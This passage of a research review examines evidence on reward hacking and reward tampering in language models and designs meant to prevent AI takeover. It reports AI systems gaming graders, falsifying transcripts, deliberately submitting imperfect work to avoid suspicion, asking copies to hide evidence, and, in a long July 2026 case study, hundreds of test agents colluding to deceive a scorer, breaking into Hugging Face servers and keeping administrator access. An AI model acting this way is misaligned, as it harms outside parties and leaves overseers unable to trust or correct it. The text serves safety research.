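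METR also reports that OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The post gives few details. OpenAI had the right to review it before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. These incidents are relevant to Mallen's question of whether copies of a reward-seeker would cooperate, but without knowing what the copies stood to gain, we can't say whether they shared a goal or one followed the other's instructions.

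### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) extends the two-copy method described earlier from coding style to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without breaking the promise.

The researchers used two versions of o3, one from early in its RL run and one from late, neither of which had received safety training. They taught one copy of each version that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught another copy the reverse.

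| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so the new belief mostly shifted the model towards honesty. Even before reading them, the model behaved as one would expect if it thought the grader cared only about finished tasks.

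Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences influenced o3 more as RL progressed, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, produced much smaller changes. This suggests that RL made o3 more attentive to the grader in particular, rather than just better at absorbing new documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained until they learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. One was gpt-oss-120b, another of OpenAI's published models. In the original model, beliefs about whether the grader preferred one way of building a list shifted the model's choice towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After the model learned to edit tests, the shift was 86 points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

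This is some of the best evidence against the view that hacking is only a bundle of narrow habits. The documents never mentioned test files, and a habit of editing test files shouldn't affect how a model writes a list. The gpt-oss-120b model seems to have learned more generally to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The two models also differed, which shows that the same kind of training doesn't always produce this tendency to the same degree.

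All the evidence of growth over RL comes from one training run, and most of the tests are short. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that its documents were poor. The method may also stop working on models that notice someone has altered their beliefs. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised that a prompt setting a grader's wishes against a user's was a test, and it sided with the user.

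Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's safety. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking of a grader when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

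Removing the model's thoughts about the grader lowered its reward, so those thoughts were helping it score well. This answers one of the questions that Turner's argument raises, because RL would strengthen thoughts that help in this way. These results don't show how far ahead the models look. A model that breaks a promise to pass its current task benefits within a single episode, and may have no interest in reward beyond it.

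### Flaws in learned reward models

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained attacking models to find text, meaningful or not, that reward models used in RLHF would score as highly as possible. Their main target was a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark.

| Text scored by the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 |
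| Random strings of tokens | −3.42 |
| Optimised gibberish, first method | 33.64 |
| Optimised gibberish, second method | 43.78 |

The optimised text consisted of repeated fragments in several languages. All 800 samples from the second method scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. The average gap was 26.3, which, under the formula that converts score gaps into preferences, would mean odds of roughly 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

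This is hacking, since the reward model's code and inputs are intact. The gibberish resembles the card in front of the camera in Cohen's thought experiment, because it earns a high number that has nothing to do with what people want. Unlike the card, though, the gibberish was hard to find. Random strings scored badly, and before training the second attacking model beat GPT-5's answers only about 1% of the time. It improved because the reward model graded its output repeatedly. The result supports Cohen's fourth assumption, that an agent loses little by experimenting, only for an agent that can have its output scored many times without consequences.

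Zhang and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF with that penalty would be less likely to produce gibberish, though it could still find less extreme flaws.

*Alignment Tampering* examines how a language model can influence the data used to train its reward model. Raters choose between answers that the language model itself wrote, and their choices show which answer was better but not why. The researchers trained a model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor ones didn't. Judges preferred the answers with the word because they were better, and a reward model trained on those choices learned to favour the word itself. After RL, the share of answers containing it had risen from about 19% to 100%.

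The bias also builds up in a simpler procedure, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. One version of the model used the word in 45.4% of its answers. If an answer with the word always beat one without it, the better of two answers would contain it 1 − 0.546² = 70% of the time. The measured rate was 65.0% for the best of two and 97.2% for the best of 16.

An unbiased reward model from elsewhere didn't prevent the bias from growing, because the answers with the word really were better. When the researchers made answers with and without the word about equally good, the bias stopped growing. Repeated rounds of fresh feedback slowed its growth, but also slowed the improvement in quality.

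The researchers tested nine other traits only by picking the best of several answers, without further RL. This amplified all nine, including sexism, promotion of brands and statements in favour of the model's own survival. The model wasn't planning to spread these traits or trying to raise its reward, since the researchers had built in the link between the trait and good answers. They say it is an open question whether such links arise naturally. But a model that aimed to preserve one of its traits could do its best work whenever it showed that trait, and so resist correction without changing the code or the scores.

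OpenAI's chatbots may have provided an unintended partial example. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Rogero recounts that OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to answers about such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on text from the models that had learned to mention them. The bias began in the reward model rather than in the language model's own answers, but training amplified it and passed it on in much the same way.

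### The results by type of behaviour

The table marks a result as spontaneous if nobody set out to teach the model to cheat. "Pursuit of reward" refers to a separate premise, which Turner disputes, that training leads a model to aim at reward.

| Evidence | Hacking or tampering | Trained, prompted or spontaneous | Attempt to keep control of reward or resist correction | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
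| Denison and others, 2024 | Tampering, but training ignored the edited files | Trained on milder cheats, then spontaneous | Rewrote its reward code, with no effect on training | Assumption 1 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Hacking | Trained | Interfered with monitors and sabotaged safety research | Whether hacking leads to acts against oversight |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Hacking | Trained | None tested, though monitors caught fewer hacks | Whether scruples survive RL |
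| o3 in METR's 2025 tests | Both, with no reward at stake | Spontaneous, despite prompts against it | None reported | Assumption 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Hacking | Spontaneous | Asked another copy to conceal evidence, in an incident outside the tests | Assumption 1, and cooperation between copies |
| o3 in the tests by Højmark and colleagues | Neither, since they measured aims | Beliefs trained, attention to the grader spontaneous | None, though it broke promises to a supervisor | Pursuit of reward |
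| Test-editing models in the same study | Tampering in training, then tests of aims | Trained | None tested | Pursuit of reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hacking | Trained | None | Assumption 4 |
| *Alignment Tampering* | Tampering with feedback, but not to raise reward | Trained | None, though picking the best answers amplified statements in favour of self-preservation | Whether people can correct a trained model |

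Cohen predicts that agents planning for long-term reward won't tamper openly while people can still stop them. o3 cheated openly in 2025 and explained its methods in its output, so it either didn't plan that far ahead or didn't expect any consequences. Some later models have been less open. Højmark and colleagues report, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that the model gained unauthorised access to a test's correct answers and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious.

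A model planning for the long term would conceal cheating in this way, but a model that cares only about its current score also has reason to, because a grader who noticed the cheat would cancel the score. A better sign of a long horizon would be a model giving up an easy, undetectable cheat on one task to improve its position on later ones, and none of these experiments tested for that. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch. It says it would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

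## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the agents' interest in their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published its own account of the attack, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers.

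### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

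Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a service that supplied them all with software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas, and others replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, though different tallies in the investigators' report add up to between about 68,000 and 75,000.

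On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The attack grew rapidly the next day, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

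### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of the board's first message, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would also read the transcript, the record of each agent's work, to check that the agent had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check.

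The agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. One agent with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others. Some tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, some tried to falsify their transcripts, and others looked for ways to interfere with the grading. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, falsifying a transcript would be input tampering, and interfering with the grading program would be tampering with the reward function, if the score counts as a reward.

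The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. Some thought part of the scorer might run on Hugging Face's computers, but the agents assigned to look for a connection to their test found none. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive each expressed.

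| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get the scorer's code, or other information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records.

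OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since most agents did mention solutions or records, but the investigators' account fits the evidence better. An agent that was confident its task was impossible had little use for a stolen solution, the board could already produce the flags, and OpenAI's own report also describes attempts to trick the scorer. The 60% and 30% are less distinct than they look, though, because an agent could want another agent's records either to copy a solution or to learn about the scorer.

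This behaviour is close to what Cohen's first two assumptions describe. The agents formed a sensible hypothesis about how their score was produced and went to great lengths to get more information. Their hypothesis was wrong, and the mistake made them tamper more. If they had known how simple the scorer was, they could have submitted the flags and stopped.

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer handles the answer. Some agents got around this limit by arranging for information to reach the message board after they had submitted, and one of these attempts revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A group with a shared memory can learn about its scoring over many runs, even if no member ever sees its own score.

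### How far to trust the evidence on motive

The investigators inferred motives mostly from the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. Such reasoning can mislead, but there are some grounds for taking it seriously here. OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, because that would teach models to make their reasoning look good. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about plans to falsify their recorded actions, and showed no interest in falsifying the reasoning itself.

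The records for those days are nearly complete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely author. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases. They found no sign that any agent had managed to alter the record of something it had already done.

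The analysis is less reliable than the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and motive tagging, and the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but it made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. That bias could make the agents seem more reasonable than they were, but it would not obviously create an interest in the scorer where there was none. The message board also suggests that the interest was real, since most of the messages in the day and a half before the attack were about ways to fool the evaluation.

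OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

### A test score and a training reward

OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations to measure what its models could do, and its report gives no indication that the scores were used in training. If they weren't, successful cheating would not have been reinforced, just as o3's cheating in METR's tests was not.

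OpenAI found that the models' earlier training had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools couldn't do, so it took control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the attack. Agents in training had also been leaving each other messages since May, and during one run the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

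This history could have given the agents either a general aim of scoring well or a set of habits for tasks that seem blocked. Mallen's model distinguishes between the two. The scale of the attack favours a general aim, since no reported training episode resembled a campaign by hundreds of agents to deceive an imagined scorer. But most elements of the attack had appeared separately in training, and the message board may have been enough for the agents to combine them.

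OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with the instructions and software of its consumer products. A model with a fixed drive to get a high score by any means should not change this much, unless it took the instructions as a clue to what the scorer would penalise.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

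Agents on the board repeatedly risked their own runs to help other copies, which a model that wanted only the reward for its own episode would not do. Some ways of learning about the scorer could crash the run of the agent that tried them, and coordinators recruited volunteers. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that called themselves "poisoned" because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Wijk and colleagues saw a number of volunteers end or disable their own runs this way.

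Most volunteers had little to lose, which explains why they might not mind the risk but not why they would take it. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that it would forfeit its chance, but agreed under pressure from the others, reasoning that its prospects might already be near zero. Another had come up with one of these experiments but, as a self-interested agent would, removed its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

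Suppose an agent thinks it still has a 5% chance of passing, and that an experiment would eliminate this chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by two percentage points each. The agent would lose 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 6. A strict reward-seeker would refuse, but an agent that cared about another agent's pass even 1% as much as its own would accept, because 1% of 6 is 0.06. The volunteers' behaviour therefore rules out pure concern for their own episodes, but a slight concern for the others would be enough to produce it.

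That concern could have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the improvised message boards grew out of this. Some volunteers also seem to have treated messages on the board as orders, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective". A third possibility is that the model was always aiming for something like passing scores for everyone working on the test, rather than for its own score.

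This counts against the idea that the agents were reward-seekers of the simplest kind. It also removes a reason for reassurance, because the July agents had little of the trouble cooperating that Mallen describes for copies of a reward-seeker. They shared discoveries freely, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour, were rare.

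Ethical concerns influenced the agents less than loyalty did. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one agent that decided to stay out because it judged another agent's activity on Hugging Face to be malicious. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

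The refusal matters for Thorstad's objection because it shows that the same training could produce an agent that declined on moral grounds. But it had almost no effect on the outcome, since hundreds of other agents went ahead. It also didn't lead to a warning. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none in which an agent tried.

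### Whether any agent tried to secure its score for good

Neither account of the July attack describes an agent trying to defend its score the way Cohen's agent would. The agents wanted a passing score on one task, and would have had nothing left to protect once the scorer recorded a pass. They didn't try to take over OpenAI's training, prevent their own shutdown, or keep Hugging Face from repairing its systems. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, one agent considered obtaining a new credential elsewhere but decided to wait, and another told the board that the access no longer worked.

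Hugging Face's computers were also not part of the reward channel, and the people who ran them had no power over the agents' scores. The agents attacked Hugging Face for information. The July attack therefore supports the early premises of Cohen's argument, about how agents learn what determines their score, much more than the later ones. But it shows that a system can seriously harm outsiders well before it has any reason to seek control.

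Some agents did seek lasting access to their tools. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run created a permanent administrator account in the software service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after an outage. On 19 July, copies of a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The access outlasted the agents that first obtained it, though they may not have planned for that.

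Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the improvised message board stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the board on 27 June and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. They didn't connect their agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended.

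The agents made little effort to avoid human attention. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people, although some gave malicious code harmless-looking descriptions. Like o3's open cheating, this suggests that they weren't planning for long-term reward, or didn't consider how people would react.

### A large step towards takeover, or a stubborn attempt at a task

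Cotra expected the investigation to find agents that wanted to steal answer keys, and she came away alarmed. She personally feels that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the attack is more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Those hacks typically involved one agent editing a test or reading an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents ran research projects that outlasted individual members, and they tried to hide what they had done.

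She thinks a second jump this large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expects leading models to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden group could then recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of later systems, when governments and armed forces might already depend on them.

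Readers objected that most ways of overpowering humanity won't exist in six months, but Cotra's six-month estimate covers only the hidden group, and she gives no date for the later steps. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no network connection. Better isolation would have prevented the attack whatever the agents wanted, so some of the distance Cotra measures reflects weak containment as well as the agents' aims.

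The rival reading is that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their task, and communicated and deceived because doing so helped. OpenAI took this view at first, saying that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis and works there, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Both statements came before the August reports. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

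This reading explains the agents' persistence without assuming they wanted power. But the task was to exploit a particular weakness, and the agents knew it. In the transcripts investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. An agent trying to do the task as written would have reported that it was impossible. These agents persistently pursued a passing score by trying to deceive whatever awarded it.

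Cotra's figure of more than half is hard to assess because nobody has defined the scale. By her own measures, the change since early 2026 is clearly large. The rest of the way may be harder, since agents that want their tests marked as passed have no obvious use for a country's armed forces. But the first stage of her scenario doesn't require agents to want power. Agents that only wanted to pass would benefit from hidden tools, shared notes and stolen credentials that lasted from one test to the next, and the July agents had begun to accumulate all of these.

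## Designs and rules meant to break a premise of the argument

The takeover argument depends on all its premises, so a designer could defeat it by making any one of them false. Cohen and colleagues (2022) discuss five ways to do this and give their main concern about each. Other researchers have since developed training methods for language models, and Cohen and Bengio have each backed proposals to avoid building such agents.

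### Short horizons

An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the second and fourth assumptions, because testing would sacrifice too much of that reward and a takeover would bring reward too late to matter to it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he has a hard time imagining a disaster from an agent that optimises only the next hour's reward.

He worries about how far developers will extend the agent's time horizon, and about what marks its end. If a timer ends the agent's hour, an agent that could disable the timer within that hour would no longer be limited to it. Developers should therefore ask how long it would take to break the timer, which may be much less than the time needed to take over the world.

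A short horizon also makes an agent less useful, because it has no reason to work for results beyond that horizon. To avoid this, Cohen proposes sealing the agent in a room with an operator, who reads its text and gives it reward. The agent cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. Sensors end the episode early if they detect an information leak. He thinks engineers could probably make such a room secure against an agent of any ability, which would also break the fifth assumption.

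The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from persuading them to do something after they leave. It could also learn from all its earlier episodes, since designers can choose what an agent learns from separately from what it cares about. But the agent could be useful only through what that one person understood.

Chat models have short horizons, but developers have since moved towards longer tasks and more internet access, whereas Cohen's design limits the agent to short tasks in a sealed room.

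### Imitation

An imitator does what it predicts a person would do. It doesn't choose actions for their reward, so the second assumption fails. Cohen would prefer developers to use imitation and ignore his other suggestions. He argues that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be badly wrong about how people behave. He acknowledges that others in AI safety disagree.

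Their disagreement has some basis. A million fast copies of one person would be in a position that no person has ever been in, so human history is weak evidence of what they would do. Bengio and his co-authors also worry that training an AI to imitate people passes on human drives to it.

Cohen himself worries that people will want more than human-level work, which imitation alone doesn't aim for. This has happened with language models, where developers add RL to make the models more capable.

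### Quantilisation

Quantilisation is a compromise between imitating a person and maximising reward. A quantiliser set to the best 10% ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward, then picks at random from the top tenth, weighting each action by how likely the person was to take it.

This weakens the second assumption because the agent no longer searches for the best possible plan. It also limits how likely a bad plan can become. If the imitator gives a plan probability p, and the quantiliser picks from the best fraction q, the plan's probability is at most p/q. Suppose the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to a takeover plan with very high reward:

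| Quantiliser picks from | Highest possible chance of the plan |
|---|---|
| The best 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
| The best 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The best 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The best 1 in a million, or fewer | Certain |

Cohen thinks that even a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser would be unlikely to take over if it imitated people exactly, but he worries that it won't. In any slightly new situation, a good predictor gives small probabilities to many actions that no person would take, because it can't rule them out. A very selective quantiliser would then choose among those actions, so in practice it would be a maximiser. He suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and asks for a demonstration the rest of the time.

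Picking the best of several answers from a language model is a rough form of quantilisation. Picking the best of 16 makes any type of answer at most 16 times as likely. But it also amplifies whatever quirks the model started with, as the experiments on the word "AI" showed.

The penalty meant to stop a language model from drifting too far from its starting point during RL has a similar purpose. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with relying on this penalty when the starting model is purely a predictor. Some arithmetic shows how such a penalty can fail. The usual measure of drift, KL divergence, is ln(1/p) for a model that always follows a plan to which the starting model gave probability p. For a one-in-a-million plan, this is about 13.8, or 0.014 per step over 1,000 steps, which a modest gain in reward could outweigh.

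### Risk aversion

Cohen's remedy is a pessimistic agent, which acts on the worst case among the models it finds plausible. In the example of the box and the camera, suppose all of its models predict that honest work earns at least 0.6 a step. One model predicts that holding a card in front of the camera earns 1, another predicts 0.6, and a third predicts 0 because the operators will switch the agent off. The agent therefore values the card at 0 and keeps working. It may well suspect that reward follows the camera, but it doesn't run the test, so the second assumption fails.

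Such an agent would do very little on its own. Cohen therefore adds a mentor, who could be a human, to act for the agent whenever all its options look bad. The agent sees that the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster and gradually becomes willing to take similar ones. Eventually it earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen expects it could do better than people, because it could safely generalise a good deal from watching them.

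He is concerned about how pessimistic to make the agent. If it discards the model in which the operators switch it off, the card looks attractive again, but if it keeps too many models, it calls the mentor constantly.

The design is theoretical, but Cohen praises a similar, practical method called RAMBO. It trains one neural network to choose actions and another to predict their effects as unfavourably as the recorded data allow. Its developers tested it on offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of past data. Those tests didn't involve language models, but Cohen thinks it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman.

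### Inferring goals from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, works out what they are trying to achieve, and pursues that, without receiving a reward from them.

Cohen argues that the same ambiguity returns here, even though the design seems to avoid the reward channel, because records of human behaviour still have to reach the agent's computer. One hypothesis is that people acted to get what they wanted, and another is that they acted so that the computer would receive records of human-like actions. Both fit all the data, and an agent that adopted the second would take control of the computer to keep the records coming. Cohen concedes that the second hypothesis may seem less plausible from the start than the corresponding hypothesis about reward, so inverse RL may at least weaken the third assumption.

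Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about a version called cooperative inverse RL, in which the agent treats the user's actions as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. The agent can't tamper with that function, and under certain assumptions its only incentive to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This still isn't entirely safe, because an agent with a strong enough incentive to get information might interrogate the user by force.

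Much depends on the rule that tells the agent how to interpret evidence, which designers have to write because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the rule from data. If they assume that users act more or less rationally, the agent may misread evidence that it has corrupted. It might also judge a genuine correction uninformative and ignore it. This is another form of Cohen's problem, because designers still have to supply the link between the message and what it stands for.

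Language-model developers use a related idea when they train reward models on people's choices, but the language model doesn't itself infer what people want.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace another remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked in 2007 on agents that could rewrite their own code. An agent that can change its reward function normally expects future rewards to come from whatever function is in place by then. In current-reward-function optimisation, it scores imagined futures with the function it has now. If s is the state of the world and θ the settings of the reward function, the two agents maximise different sums at step k:

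Ordinary agent: R(s_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + …

Current-reward-function agent: R(s_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_k) + …

Suppose the grid of rocks and diamonds contains two rocks and one diamond, and the settings wrongly give a reward of 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. An ordinary agent flips the diamond setting, brings in everything, and gets 3 per step. The other agent scores the same plan with the current settings, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Bringing in only the rocks gives 2, so it has no reason to change the settings. Even if it knew exactly where its reward came from, as the first four assumptions imply, it would gain nothing by rewriting the reward function.

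But this agent is collecting rocks, and its users want diamonds. How it responds to correction depends on how it plans. One version foresees that new settings would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user to keep the old ones. It resists human correction even though it has no incentive to tamper. A second version plans as if today's settings will govern everything it does later, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In the grid, it receives the corrected settings and goes on to gather diamonds.

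The second version is better for keeping people in control, but it won't protect its reward function from accidents. The result also depends on assumptions that can fail. For instance, if other people can see the agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Input tampering needs a separate remedy, because an agent that leaves its reward function intact can still tape fake diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest Hibbard's approach of applying the reward function to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. The reward function then has to interpret that model correctly. Even with both remedies, developers still have to specify a good reward function.

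The analysis covers what the training objective encourages, but not a trained network whose own aims differ from that objective. A language model also has no explicit reward function for scoring imagined futures. Everitt and colleagues leave practical, scalable algorithms as the next step.

### Approval in place of results

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried a form of short horizon on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine myopic optimisation with "non-myopic approval". Each step earns

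r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Training strengthens a step according to this sum alone. Ordinary RL would add the rewards from later steps.

The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. A step that sets up a later cheat gets no credit when the cheat succeeds, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the cheat. MONA therefore removes the reward from long plans on which the second assumption depends.

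Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model earned reward for writing correct tests, then for code that passed them. Under ordinary RL it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Under MONA it scored lower on its own tests and higher on a hidden set of good ones.
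- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer and cash flow a guide that worked 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Under MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
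- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent with a long horizon pushed an obstacle in front of the camera and scored with both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

Blocking the camera is reward tampering in the strict sense. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the project's released data that a neural network trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples what to approve. His best agent never blocked the camera either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most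 of that gap may come from too little training.

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would decide about the loan, the agent went back to hinting at nationality. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks good before seeing its results.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as hard-coding test answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. It also can't remove aims that a model acquired in other ways, for example from pretraining.

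MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended monitoring the systems of the time for reward hacking instead, and keeping MONA for systems whose cheating people can no longer detect. An overseer who judged each step would probably not have approved the OpenAI agent's break-in to a store of code during training, however good the finished library was.

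### Permission to hack

Permissive training prompts try to change what a model learns from hacking, without trying to prevent the hacking itself. They reduced wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the method as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of the situations that a released model normally meets. The method is meant to break the premise that a trained model will have no scruples strong enough to restrain it.

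*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model learned to hack in nearly every attempt. It then became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, including one in which it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system for it from being introduced. When the training prompt said that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model hacked just as much but misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack.

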